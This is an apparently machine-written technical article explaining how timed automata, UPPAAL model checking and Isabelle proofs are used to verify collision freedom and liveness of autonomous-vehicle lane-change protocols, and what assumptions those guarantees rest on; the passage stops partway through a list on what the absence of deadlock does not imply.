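# Model checking lane-change controllers with timed automata: what it guarantees for autonomous vehicles and what it does not

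## Timed automata, UPPAAL and the lane-change problem

Model checking is a way to test a system's design by computer. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. A program called a model checker then searches every state the model can reach to check whether the statement is true. Where timing matters, the model is often a timed automaton, which is a finite state machine with clocks. Rajeev Alur and David Dill developed the theory of timed automata at Stanford around 1990. The best-known tool for checking them is UPPAAL, which two Scandinavian universities develop. Researchers have applied timed automata and UPPAAL to the software that decides when an autonomous car may change lanes. They want to prove that cars following the same rules never collide, and that a car trying to change lanes eventually does so.

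### What a lane change asks of a controller

To change lanes on a motorway, a car has to choose a lane, check that it has space, settle any conflict with another driver who wants the same space, move across, and finish. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions on most of these steps for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h. The system needs a reason to leave its lane, such as a slower vehicle ahead. It must find enough free space in the target lane, or expect the space to open shortly. It must not collide with a vehicle entering the target lane from the other side, and it has to judge that vehicle's intentions from its indicator and movement. The car should move sideways in one continuous motion, but the system may break off the change and steer back if the situation requires.

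Several of these conditions include times in seconds. When a car approaches from behind in the target lane, the lane change may not normally force it to brake harder than 3 m/s². That limit applies from 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre starts if, for at least a second beforehand, the system had the approaching car in full view while its own car was already moving sideways. Otherwise it applies from 1.4 seconds. New standards are still appearing. In March 2026 the international standards body ISO (2026) published requirements and test procedures for lane changes that a motorway system decides to make while it, not the human, is driving.

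Deciding to change lanes is separate from steering the car across. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on systems that assist a human driver, calls the planning and choice of manoeuvres tactical functions and the basic actions that control the vehicle's motion operational functions. Work on lane changes with timed automata deals almost entirely with the tactical part. Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, separates the car's dynamics from the question of which car may occupy which stretch of road. In that model, a car first claims the space it wants and then reserves it, and the model leaves out the curve it steers to get there. This leaves a small number of decisions with time limits, which a timed automaton can express.

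### The timed automaton

Behrmann, David and Larsen (2004), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal*, define a timed automaton as a tuple (L, l₀, C, A, E, I):

- L is a finite set of locations, the nodes of a graph, and l₀ is the location where the automaton starts.
- C is a set of clocks. Each clock holds a real number, and all of them advance at the same rate.
- A is a set of actions.
- E is a set of edges between locations. Each edge has an action, a guard, and a set of clocks that it resets to zero.
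- I gives each location an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there.

A guard is a condition for taking the edge. It compares a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with a whole number, and may join several such comparisons with "and".

The state of the automaton is its current location together with the value of every clock. It changes through delays and actions. In a delay of length d, every clock increases by d and the location stays the same, and the location's invariant must hold throughout. In an action, the automaton takes an edge whose guard is true, which resets the clocks named on that edge to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The invariant of the new location must hold after the reset. A run is a sequence of delays and actions that starts in l₀ with all clocks at zero.

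Three locations, Cruise, Signal and Move, are enough to model a car that signals, waits 1 to 3 seconds, and then takes 2 to 4 seconds to change lanes. Clock x measures the time since the latest step began, and clock y measures the time since the indicator came on.

| Location | Invariant | Edge out | Guard | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | none | to Signal | none | x and y |
| Signal | x ≤ 3 | to Move | x ≥ 1 | x |
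| Move | x ≤ 4 | to Cruise | x ≥ 2 | none |

In one run the car cruises for 12.5 seconds and then signals, entering Signal with x = y = 0. After 1.7 seconds it starts to move, so that x = 0 and y = 1.7. After another 3.1 seconds it is back in Cruise with x = 3.1 and y = 4.8. Any other wait in Signal between 1 and 3 seconds would give a different run, so even this small automaton has infinitely many runs.

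The upper limit of 3 seconds is in the invariant because a guard permits an edge but cannot force the automaton to take it. Behrmann and colleagues show the difference on an automaton with a single loop. With the guard x ≥ 2 and the invariant x ≤ 3, the loop fires between 2 and 3 time units after each reset. If the modeller deletes the invariant and writes both bounds into the guard, the automaton may wait until x exceeds 3, after which the guard can never be true again. The model is then in deadlock, meaning that no action is ever possible. The same mistake in the lane-change example would allow the car to stay in its lane forever with the indicator blinking. The original theory had no invariants. Bengtsson and Yi explain in *Timed Automata* that Alur and Dill instead marked some locations as accepting and counted only those runs that visit an accepting location infinitely often. Later authors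 replaced this method with invariants, which UPPAAL uses.

Modelling traffic takes a network of automata running side by side. The network's state lists the location of each automaton and all the clock values. An edge marked c! sends on channel c and an edge marked c? receives, and the two fire together in a single step if both guards are true. UPPAAL also has broadcast channels, on which one sender reaches every automaton that is ready to receive and never waits for one, much like a direction indicator. Alur and Dill stress that their clocks are "fictitious" and refer to one global time, so they do not represent the separate clocks of separate machines. Two cars in such a model therefore agree exactly on how much time has passed, unless the modeller builds in a disagreement.

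### From infinitely many clock values to finitely many cases

A clock can hold any non-negative real number, so a program cannot list every state. It could round time to fixed ticks, but the tick size, chosen in advance, would limit the model's accuracy. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) keeps time continuous and shows that most differences between clock values have no effect on what the automaton can do next.

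Guards compare clocks with whole numbers, so the whole-number part of each clock decides which guards are true now. The order of the fractional parts decides which clock will reach its next whole number first. If the automaton never compares a clock with anything larger than some constant, the clock's exact value stops mattering once it passes that constant. Alur and Dill therefore put two sets of clock values in the same region if they agree on the whole-number parts (or the fact that a clock is past its largest constant), on which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and on the order of the fractional parts. From any two states with the same location and region, the automaton can perform the same sequences of actions, though perhaps after slightly different delays.

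The number of regions is finite. With two clocks whose largest constants are 2 and 1, the plane of clock values splits into 28 regions, made up of 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. For n clocks with largest constants c₁ to cₙ, Alur and Dill prove an upper bound of n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2). This bound is loose, giving 192 for the example with 28 regions, but the actual number also grows quickly. Raising the constants to 3 and 2 gives 60 regions in each location, by Bengtsson and Yi's count.

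Tools therefore work with larger pieces. A zone is a set of clock values that a list of bounds on clocks and on differences between clocks can describe. To follow an edge, the tool starts with a zone, keeps the part that satisfies the guard, applies the resets, and lets time pass as far as the next invariant allows. In the example, the car is in Signal with x = y and both between 0 and 3. The guard x ≥ 1 leaves the values from 1 to 3. Resetting x gives x = 0 with y still between 1 and 3. As time passes in Move both clocks grow together, so their difference stays what it was, and the invariant stops x at 4. The resulting zone is

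0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 1 ≤ y − x ≤ 3.

UPPAAL stores a zone as a difference bound matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for each clock and for an artificial clock 0 whose value is always zero. Each entry is the upper limit on the row's clock minus the column's clock:

| | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **x** | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| **y** | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The −1 at the top right means 0 − y ≤ −1, or y ≥ 1. The 7 at the bottom left follows from two other entries, y − x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4, and appears nowhere in the automaton itself. It means that, in this design, the car is never still moving across more than 7 seconds after its indicator came on. Finding the tightest value for every entry is a shortest-path problem on a graph whose nodes are the clocks. According to Uppsala University's *UPPAAL tutorial*, the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of clocks. Once the entries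 are as tight as possible, the tool can check whether one zone lies inside another by comparing the two matrices entry by entry.

Even in this example, there are far fewer zones than regions. If 4 and 7 are the largest constants for x and y, each location has 216 regions, and the single zone for Move covers 61 of them. The whole automaton needs only four pairs of location and zone: one for Signal, one for Move, and two for Cruise (one before the first lane change and one after it).

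There can be infinitely many zones, whereas the number of regions is finite. Bengtsson and Yi give the example of a loop that resets x every 10 time units while y keeps running, so that y − x takes the values 0, 10, 20, 30 and so on. The only test on y is y ≥ 20, so its exact value above 20 is irrelevant, and the tool can merge all the larger cases into one. This merging, called normalisation, makes the search finite. It needs a more careful version when guards compare two clocks with each other, because the simple version can report an unreachable location as reachable, as Bengtsson and Yi show with a second automaton.

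UPPAAL keeps one list of location-zone pairs still to explore and another of pairs already explored. It takes a pair from the first list and stops if the pair contains a target state. If an explored zone for the same location already covers this one, UPPAAL drops the pair; otherwise it computes the pair's successors and adds them to the first list. If the first list empties before a target state is found, no target state is reachable.

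Alur and Dill proved that deciding whether a timed automaton has any accepting run is PSPACE-complete. The problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model, but it is as hard as any problem solvable within that limit, and nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Srivathsan (2022) reports in *Reachability in timed automata* that deciding whether a run can reach a given location is also PSPACE-complete for automata with two or more clocks, and is easier only with a single clock. In one of Srivathsan's examples, an automaton has two locations and three clocks, and a run must perform two actions at every time unit from 1 to 100 to get from one location to the other. Changing the 100 to 1,000 adds one digit to the model and 1,800 actions to the shortest run. Adding cars also makes checking harder, because each further copy of the lane-change automaton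 adds two clocks and triples the number of possible combinations of locations.

### Asking UPPAAL a question

Srivathsan calls UPPAAL the leading tool in the field. Its modelling language adds whole-number variables, arrays and channels to the basic automaton, so a model can record, for instance, which car holds which lane. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* lists five forms of query the user can type, built from E ("there is a run") or A ("on all runs") and <> ("at some point") or [] ("at every point"). If the example automaton is named Car, the five forms are as follows.

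| Query | Plain meaning | Driving question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E<> Car.Move | Some run reaches such a state | Can the car ever start to change lanes? | Yes |
| A[] (Car.Move imply y <= 7) | Every reachable state is like this | Is the car never still moving across after 7 seconds? | Yes |
| E[] Car.Cruise | Some run is like this throughout | Can the car stay in its lane for ever? | Yes |
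| A<> Car.Move | Every run gets there at some point | Will the car change lanes whatever happens? | No |
| Car.Signal --> Car.Move | Whenever the first holds, the second follows on every run | Does a car that signals always get to move? | Yes |

The fourth answer is "no" because Cruise has no invariant, so the car never has to signal. The fifth form, "leads to", asks only about cars that have signalled, so it is usually the more useful way to check whether a controller gets anything done.

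The five query forms reduce to two kinds of search. A[] p says that p holds in every reachable state, which means no run reaches a state where p fails, so it is the negation of E<> not p. A<> p is true exactly when no run avoids p forever, so it is the negation of E[] not p. UPPAAL does not allow these forms to be nested, except in "leads to". An engineer therefore cannot ask directly whether, from every situation a car might reach, it could still find some way to change lanes.

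When a single run settles a query, UPPAAL can print that run as a trace, a list of delays and actions that the user can replay step by step in a simulator. If the run shows a required property to be false, the trace is a counterexample. Suppose two cars, each modelled by a copy of the example automaton, drive on either side of an empty middle lane and both try to enter it. The query A[] not (Car1.Move and Car2.Move) fails, as this five-step trace shows: the first car signals, the second car signals, one second passes, the first car moves, the second car moves. Both cars keep to their time limits, but the design has no rule about who goes first, and the trace shows the engineer where in the run such a rule has to act.

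### Safety and liveness

The statement that two cars never enter the same space is a safety property. Behrmann and colleagues describe such properties as "something bad will never happen". In Schwammberger's model, the bad thing is a collision, which includes driving into another car's braking distance. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, here that a car which wants to change lanes does so. The two are in tension, since a controller that never leaves its lane satisfies every safety property about lane changes but fails this liveness property.

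A finite trace is enough to refute a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a collision. No finite trace of a working system can refute a liveness property. If a car has waited ten minutes for a gap, one may still come later. Refuting a liveness property takes a complete run in which the required event never happens. Under UPPAAL's definition of E[], a run is complete if it goes on for ever, or if it ends in a state where time can pass without limit or from which there is no way out. The Uppsala tutorial gives the simplest case, an automaton that may leave its first location but can idle there for ever because the location has no invariant. Adding an invariant that limits the stay fixes this.

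Since a computer cannot print an endless run, the tool looks for a loop, a series of steps that leads back to where it began without passing through the good state. UPPAAL's simulator marks the repeating steps in red. Two cars that both signal, both give way and both signal again would produce such a loop. Bengtsson and Yi note that detecting loops takes a lot of computation, which is why most work on timed systems has gone into safety properties. A loop may also be an artefact of the model if it is a Zeno run, which packs infinitely many actions into a finite time, something no car can do.

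An engineer can sometimes replace a liveness property with a safety property by setting a deadline. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a system to complete a lane change "without undue delay", but gives no figure, so a model checker can only treat the requirement as liveness. Completing the change "within 7 seconds of signalling" is a safety property, and a single finite trace in which the car is still between lanes after 7 seconds refutes it. The stricter wording takes less computation to check and is more informative for a passenger, but the engineer must know how long the wait for a gap can last, which in dense traffic depends on the other drivers.

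## The claim-and-reserve protocol and its proof of collision freedom

Two cars on either side of an empty lane can move into it at the same time unless a rule determines which may go. In the 1990s, the California PATH project (Partners for Advanced Transit and Highways) worked on such rules for its planned automated motorways, where cars would travel fast in tightly spaced convoys called platoons. In one PATH report, *Design Of Platoon Maneuver Protocols For IVHS*, a platoon's controller must negotiate successfully with its neighbours before it can start a manoeuvre. Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry (1997) also considered the cars' motion in *A Verified Hybrid Controller For Automated Vehicles*. They worked out conditions under which a set of continuous controllers is safe, and designed a scheme for switching between them.

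Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, in *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (2011), found gaps in PATH's treatment of lane changes. The project's lane-change protocol did not cover the case where cars are driving in both the target lane and the lane next to it. A 1998 article by Lygeros and colleagues allowed low-speed collisions and only outlined its induction over the number of cars. It also left out the case a lane-change protocol most needs to settle, where two cars try to enter the same lane. The 2011 paper settles that case for any number of cars on a one-way motorway by leaving the cars' dynamics out of the proof.

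### Claims, reservations and the traffic snapshot

In the model, a traffic snapshot describes the whole motorway at one instant. For each car C, it gives the set of lanes the car reserves, res(C), the set of lanes it claims, clm(C), and its position, speed and acceleration. A reservation is the stretch of road that the car holds exclusively. A claim is a stretch of a neighbouring lane that the car has signalled an intention to enter, as a driver does with the indicator. Both are as long as the car's safety envelope, which is the car's physical length plus its current braking distance.

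A snapshot can change in six ways:

- Time passes. After t seconds each car has moved forward by spd · t + ½ · acc · t², and its speed has changed by acc · t.
- A car changes its acceleration.
- A car claims a lane n, written c(C, n). It may do so only if it has no claim yet and reserves a single lane, next to n.
- A car withdraws its claim, written wd c(C).
- A car turns its claim into a reservation, written r(C), and then holds two lanes.
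- A car that holds two lanes gives up one and keeps lane n, written wd r(C, n).

*Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker and Hilscher, 2015) gives a small numerical example. Car E is driving in lane 2 and claims lane 1. Its rear is at position 14 and its envelope is 13 units long, so the claim covers lane 1 from 14 to 27. Car A, further ahead, is halfway through a lane change and reserves both lanes from 28 to 38. Car B is behind E in lane 1, with its rear at 3.5 and an envelope of 11.5, so its reservation ends at 15. E's claim therefore overlaps B's reservation between 14 and 15. This is harmless because claims may overlap with anything. It would become unsafe if E turned the claim into a reservation, since B could then no longer be sure of stopping in time.

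E's controller has to detect the overlap from local information. Each car has a view that covers all lanes from a distance h behind it to a distance h ahead. The horizon h is long enough for a car at top speed to stop within it under the weakest braking. A sensor function gives the length of every other car as it appears to E. Hilscher and colleagues assume perfect knowledge for the simpler of their two designs, meaning that the sensor function returns every car's full safety envelope.

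### Two checks in Multi-lane Spatial Logic

The controllers test their views with formulas of Multi-lane Spatial Logic (MLSL), which Hilscher and colleagues designed for this purpose. A formula is true or false of a rectangular piece of road. The formula re(c) is true of a piece that is one lane wide, has some length, and is completely filled by car c's reservation. The formula cl(c) is the same for claims, and free is true of a one-lane piece with no claim or reservation in it. Angle brackets mean "somewhere": ⟨φ⟩ is true of a view if φ is true of some piece of it. The name ego stands for the car whose view it is. The lane-change controller needs two formulas, the collision check cc and the potential collision check pc:

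cc ≡ ¬∃c : c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

pc(c) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

The formula cc means that no other car's reservation overlaps this car's reservation anywhere in view. Some later papers use cc to mean that there is such an overlap. The formula pc(c) means that c is another car and that this car's claim overlaps c's reservation or c's claim. In the example, from E's point of view, cc and pc(B) are true and pc(A) is false.

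Neither formula contains a number. An early version of the logic could measure lengths, but Hilscher and colleagues report that, to their surprise, they never used this ability in the controllers or the proofs. All the arithmetic about speeds and braking distances goes into calculating the size of the envelopes, which the proof takes as given.

### The controller LCP

With perfect knowledge, each car runs a timed automaton called LCP. It has one clock x, a variable n for the car's current lane, and a variable l for its target lane. Its guards and invariants contain MLSL formulas as well as the usual clock conditions.

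| Location | What the car is doing | Invariant | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | Driving in lane n | cc | To q1: claim lane n + 1 or n − 1, if that lane exists |
| q1 | Checking a new claim | none | To q0 if pc(c) is true for some c: withdraw the claim. To q2 if it is true for no c: reset x |
| q2 | Holding a claim that overlaps nothing | pc(c) is true for no c, and x ≤ t_o | To q0 if pc(c) becomes true for some c: withdraw the claim. To q3 otherwise: reserve the lane, reset x |
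| q3 | Moving across, with both lanes reserved | x ≤ t_lc | To q0 when x ≥ t_lc: keep only lane l, set n to l |

In the example, E goes from q0 to q1, where pc(B) is true, so it withdraws its claim and stays in lane 2. If B were two units further back, its reservation would end at 13 and E could go on to q2, where it may wait up to t_o before it reserves the lane. If another car claims some of the same space in the meantime, pc becomes true and E must withdraw its claim.

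The model assumes only that the crossing takes at most t_lc. The invariant of q3 makes the car leave that state by t_lc, and the guard stops it from leaving earlier, so the car always holds both lanes for exactly that long, even if it has crossed sooner. This wastes some road, but it means the proof does not depend on how far across the car is. Schwammberger later implemented LCP in UPPAAL, which confirmed that it is safe but also showed that it lacks liveness.

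### When sensors measure only the size of other cars

Hilscher and colleagues call perfect knowledge a very strong assumption. A distance sensor can measure where another car is and how long it is, but not the distance that car needs to stop. Suppose B in the example is 4 units long. E's sensors then place B between 3.5 and 7.5, and the road from there to 14 looks free, although B needs the road up to 15 to stop.

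The problem arises only with cars behind. An envelope starts at a car's rear and extends forwards, so a car ahead in the target lane doesn't endanger E's claim if its body is outside the claimed space. The solution is to have the car behind do the check, since every car can work out its own braking distance. Each car now runs two automata in parallel, LC for changing lanes and HC for helping another car change lanes.

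LC follows LCP as far as the step into q2, where it also broadcasts a request for help. While it waits, it looks for a potential helper with the formula

ph(c) ≡ ⟨re(c) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(ego)⟩.

The sign ⌢ divides a lane into consecutive stretches, so the formula describes c's reservation, then free road, then this car's claim. The car that receives the request evaluates the same formula with the roles swapped, ⟨re(ego) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(c)⟩, in its own view, where re(ego) includes its own braking distance. In the example, ph(B) is true in E's view, but the swapped formula is false in B's view because B's envelope already reaches into E's claim.

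What happens next depends on the reply:

- If the car behind finds free road in front of its envelope and is not busy, it replies yes, and the requesting car reserves the lane. Until the lane change is over, the helper stays in its own lane and turns down any other car that wants to enter the gap.
- If the car behind is changing lanes itself, or is already helping someone else, it replies no, and the requesting car withdraws its claim.
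- If no reply has come by t_o, the requesting car checks its view again. It withdraws the claim if there is a car behind it in the target lane, and reserves the lane if there is none as far as the horizon.

B does not reply to E's request, so E withdraws its claim after t_o. The helper only confirms that a gap exists and keeps third cars out of it. HC does not make the helper slow down to create a gap.

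### The safety theorem

Safety means that no two cars' reservations overlap:

Safe ≡ ∀c, d : c ≠ d ⇒ ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

Hilscher and colleagues prove that every snapshot the traffic can reach is safe, provided that certain premises hold:

- **A1.** The traffic starts from a safe snapshot.
- **A2.** Every car has a distance controller that keeps a safe snapshot safe while time passes and while cars change their acceleration.
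- **A3.** Every car runs LCP or, in the version with helpers, LC and HC.
- **A4.** In the version with helpers, the horizon is at least as long as the safety envelope of the fastest car with the weakest brakes.

The proof picks an arbitrary car E and shows, by induction on the number of changes since the start, that no other car's reservation ever overlaps E's. Before any change, this holds by A1. Suppose it holds after k changes, and consider the next one. If time passes or a car changes its acceleration, the snapshot stays safe by A2. Making or withdrawing a claim changes no reservations. Giving up a lane shrinks a reservation, which cannot create an overlap. The only remaining change is r(E), which turns a claim into a reservation.

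LCP allows r(E) only from q2. The invariant of q2 guarantees that E's claim overlaps no other car's reservation, and the induction hypothesis guarantees the same for the space E already holds. Just before the step, then, the following is true:

¬∃c : c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨(cl(ego) ∨ re(ego)) ∧ re(c)⟩

The proof now uses the Reservation Lemma, by which the space E has reserved after r(E) is exactly the space it had reserved or claimed before. Replacing "cl(ego) ∨ re(ego)" with "re(ego)" therefore gives a true statement about the new snapshot, namely that no other car's reservation overlaps E's. If another car D makes the reservation, the same argument works with D in place of E. Linker and Hilscher later formally proved the lemma and summarized it informally: no car changes lanes without having set its turn signal.

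With helpers, LC can reserve a lane in two situations. In the first, a helper has replied yes after checking that there is free road between its envelope and E's claim. In the second, there is no car behind E within the horizon, and A4 ensures that any car beyond the horizon is too far back for its envelope to reach E.

Each step of the proof compares E with one other car, so the proof holds for any number of cars. This is an advantage over model checking the protocol, which requires the engineer to fix the number of cars beforehand.

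### How much the premises carry

A2 assumes most of what people would call driving safely. A reservation includes the braking distance, so under A2 every car stays at least its braking distance behind the car ahead. This rules out rear-end collisions within a lane by assumption, and the theorem covers only sideways movement.

A2 is also a demanding assumption during the lane change itself. When E reserves its new lane, the envelope of the car behind may end just short of E's rear. That car's distance controller must then treat E as the car ahead, with no time to adjust. While E holds two lanes, the followers in both must do the same. Hilscher and colleagues leave it to later work to show that a controller with realistic dynamics can do this. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski link the spatial model to a continuous one in a way that preserves safety.

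A3 is just as demanding, because it applies to every car on the motorway. If one driver changes lanes without a claim, the proof has no invariant to use in the step from claim to reservation, and the induction fails. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for mixed traffic. A1 is easy to satisfy, for instance with cars standing far enough apart.

A2 can be weakened if the protocol does more. *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads* (Hilscher, Linker and Olderog, 2013) extends the model to roads with oncoming traffic, where a car overtakes by pulling out, passing and moving back. The distance controller handles only cars going in the same direction, so the protocol has to exclude head-on collisions. Here the logic does need to measure lengths. Before pulling out, the car checks that its claim overlaps nothing, that there is room to return in front of the slower car, and that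 the oncoming lane is free for long enough.

Even with perfect knowledge, overtaking requires messages, because a third car could otherwise take the gap that the overtaking car needs to return to. The slower car must therefore keep its speed constant and refuse any third car's request to move in ahead of it. The distances are also much longer than on a motorway. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 17 seconds and 500 metres to overtake one travelling at 80 km/h. From this, Hilscher and colleagues estimate a horizon of 1.5 km, within which the car would have to perceive every other car's safety envelope. They acknowledge that this would require very powerful sensors.

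The 2013 paper also corrects what it calls a technical mistake in the 2011 definitions, and states that the earlier results remain valid. The mistake was in how a view restricts reservations to the lanes it contains. Taken literally, the 2011 definition removed a car that held two lanes from any view of a single lane. The formula re(c) would then have been false everywhere for a car in the middle of a lane change, which is when an overlap matters most. The repair is simple, but several experts had written and checked the proof by hand without catching the mistake.

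### The machine-checked proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person writes. In *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Linker used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to define the traffic model and an extended version of MLSL, and to prove the safety theorem. The proof takes about 200 lines and follows the same induction.

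In this version, two formulas replace the controllers. DC expresses A2: if two cars' reservations do not overlap, they still do not overlap after time has passed and cars have accelerated or braked. LC, here a formula rather than the automaton of the same name, forbids a car from turning its claim into a reservation while there is a potential collision. The theorem therefore applies to any controller that obeys these two rules, but it does not show that a particular automaton obeys them. Linker notes that showing this would also require defining the behaviour of the automata in Isabelle.

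The formalisation shows which parts of the protocol the proof needs. LC blocks a reservation even when a claim overlaps only another claim. This is stricter than necessary in a model where one car acts at a time, because overlapping claims do no harm until one becomes a reservation, and the other car's check would then detect the overlap. The stricter rule also keeps the cars safe if two of them reserve at the same instant.

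In the code of Linker's *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Archive of Formal Proofs, 2017), a car may change its motion to any function of time, and braking distances may change arbitrarily when it does. This generality strengthens the safety theorem less than it may seem to, because DC rules out every development in which two cars in a lane get too close. Linker also points out that cars that never drive would satisfy the theorem.

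When cars can measure only the physical size of other cars, Isabelle accepts the same theorem with the same proof, but the theorem no longer means that the traffic is safe. Linker named it "safety-flawed" in the code and proved that a counterexample to safety exists. In the counterexample, car e is changing lanes and car c is driving behind it. Car e detects only c's body, which is well clear of e's reservation. But c's view includes its own braking distance, and there the two reservations overlap.

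The fault is in the statement of the theorem, which evaluates safety in a single car's view. Linker repaired it with an operator that switches to another car's view. The new version of LC forbids a reservation if either car involved perceives a potential collision, and the new theorem states that each car is safe in its own view, where its full envelope is visible. Each car needs information from the other to follow the new rule, so the cars have to communicate, as they do in the 2011 design with helpers. The proof assistant had checked the original proof correctly, and it took a person to notice that the statement was too weak.

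### Undecidability

A person has to guide Isabelle partly because MLSL with length measurement is undecidable, as Linker and Hilscher proved. No algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether some traffic situation makes it true. Their proof uses the known result that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it ever halts. A two-counter machine is a simple program that can only raise, lower and test two counters.

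Linker and Hilscher encode the history of such a machine along a road. Each step takes up five stretches of equal length: a marker, the first counter, a separator, the second counter and another separator. A counter's value is the number of separate reservations in its stretch, and the lane containing the whole pattern gives the machine's current state. They construct a formula that is true of some traffic situation exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide all formulas would therefore solve the halting problem.

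A car on the road has an easier task, because it only has to check whether a formula is true of the traffic around it, not whether some conceivable traffic would make it true. Fränzle, Hansen and Ody point out in *No Need Knowing Numerous Neighbours* (2015) that a car can sample only finitely many others in real time. They show that, for any MLSL formula and any sample size, an algorithm can decide whether a sample of that size is enough to determine safely that the formula is true. When it is enough, they give a procedure for evaluating the formula. For cc and pc, the calculation amounts to checking whether two intervals in the same lane overlap.

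## Collision and deadlock as questions of reachability

Schwammberger modelled the protocol in UPPAAL by fixing the traffic at three cars, A, B and E, on a one-way motorway with four lanes. The formulas cc and pc then become comparisons between a few intervals, and the traffic can be in only finitely many situations if clock values are ignored. Some of these situations are collisions, and others might be deadlocks, in which no car can ever act again. UPPAAL checks for each by searching for a run that reaches it.

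### The UPPAAL model

UPPAAL cannot evaluate MLSL formulas directly, and it has no built-in action for claiming a lane. Schwammberger therefore stored the traffic snapshot in two arrays that every car can read, res for reservations and clm for claims. A car's entry in either array has four true-or-false values, one per lane, followed by a position and a size. At the start there are no claims, and the reservations are as follows.

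| Car | Lane | Position | Size | Interval | Lanes it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 5 | [10, 15] | 1 or 3 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 5 | [12, 17] | 1 |
| E | 3 | 40 | 5 | [40, 45] | 2 |

The size includes the braking distance. All three cars drive at the same constant speed, so the distances between them never change and the positions in the arrays stay fixed. Schwammberger calls this a strong restriction but considers it reasonable because the model is meant to test lane changes, not rear-end collisions.

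A function called intersect compares two entries. It returns true if some lane is marked in both and the two intervals meet. The intervals [p, p + s] and [q, q + t] meet unless p > q + t or q > p + s. Two further functions replace the formulas:

- cc() is true if the car's entry in res intersects no other car's entry in res.
- pc(c) is true if c is another car and this car's entry in clm intersects c's entry in res or in clm.

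The code is slightly stricter than MLSL because it treats two intervals that touch only at an endpoint as intersecting, whereas MLSL requires an overlap to have some length. This has no effect here because no two cars in this layout touch exactly.

A car claims a lane by calling a function that sets its value for that lane in clm to true. It reserves a claimed lane by calling a function that goes through the four lanes and, wherever the car has a claim, sets the reservation to true and the claim to false. Similar functions withdraw claims and reservations. Each car runs its own copy of the controller LCP with its own clock.

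Each car in this model can reserve one lane and claim nothing (4 possibilities), reserve one lane and claim a neighbouring one (6), or reserve two neighbouring lanes (3). That gives 13 situations per car and at most 13³ = 2,197 for all three. E is too far ahead to interfere with A or B. A and B overlap lengthwise between 12 and 15, so they collide whenever both reserve the same lane, as they do in 65 of their 169 joint situations. The safety check has to show that none of these 65 can be reached.

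### One conflict, step by step

Suppose A and B both want lane 1. Once both have claimed it, the lane is marked in both entries of clm. Neither 10 > 12 + 5 nor 12 > 10 + 5 is true, so intersect returns true, and each car finds a potential collision with the other. One possible run continues like this:

| Step | Action | A reserves | A claims | B reserves | B claims | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
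| 1 | A claims lane 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | A finds no conflict |
| 2 | B claims lane 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Both find a conflict |
| 3 | B withdraws its claim | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | A finds no conflict |
| 4 | A passes through q2 and reserves lane 1 | 1, 2 | – | 0 | – | No reservations overlap |
| 5 | B claims lane 1 again | 1, 2 | – | 0 | 1 | B finds a conflict with A's reservation |
| 6 | B withdraws its claim | 1, 2 | – | 0 | – | No reservations overlap |
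| 7 | A gives up lane 2 | 1 | – | 0 | – | No reservations overlap |

After step 2, A could have withdrawn instead, and B would have got the lane. LCP has no rule about which of them gives way, so UPPAAL explores both orders. For a collision, B would have to turn its claim into a reservation at step 5. The edge that does this has a guard requiring pc(c) to be false for every car c, but at step 5 pc(A) is true for B, so B cannot take it.

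### The collision query

Schwammberger added an automaton called Observer1, which runs alongside the cars and has a location named unsafe. It tests for an overlap between the reservations of any two cars, using a slightly changed version of cc(). The query is

A[] not Observer1.unsafe

UPPAAL confirmed in less than 4 seconds on average that no run takes Observer1 into that location.

Observer1 is an observer automaton. Behrmann and colleagues explain that such automata should normally detect events without changing the system they watch. The model doesn't need to force Observer1 to react to a collision, because if a collision were possible, Observer1 would react immediately in at least one run, and one such run would be enough to refute the query.

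The observer is convenient but not required. According to UPPAAL's documentation, a query can contain any expression that does not alter the state, including calls to functions that return true or false, so an engineer could call intersect for each pair of cars in the query itself. UPPAAL evaluates the query's condition only after a step is complete, never partway through the reservation function, when a lane is still claimed and already reserved.

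### The deadlock query

The other query is `A[] not deadlock`. UPPAAL's documentation defines a state with locations L and clock values v as a deadlock if, for every delay d ≥ 0, the network can take no action from (L, v + d). A state in which every car is waiting is therefore not a deadlock if one of them can act later, but it is if no edge can ever be taken again, even if time can pass forever.

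UPPAAL took 48 to 49 seconds on an ordinary workstation to confirm that the model has no deadlock, more than ten times as long as the collision query took. Schwammberger gives no reason for the difference, but the deadlock query requires more work in each state. UPPAAL only has to look up Observer1's current location to check for a collision, whereas to check for a deadlock it has to determine, for all the clock values in a zone, whether some edge can be taken after some delay.

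It is easy to read too much into the absence of deadlock. Three things in particular do not follow from it:

- **Progress.** A car that claims a lane, withdraws the claim and claims again always has another action to take, but it never changes lanes. This is a livelock, and Schwammberger found livelocks in the original controller even though the system had no deadlock.
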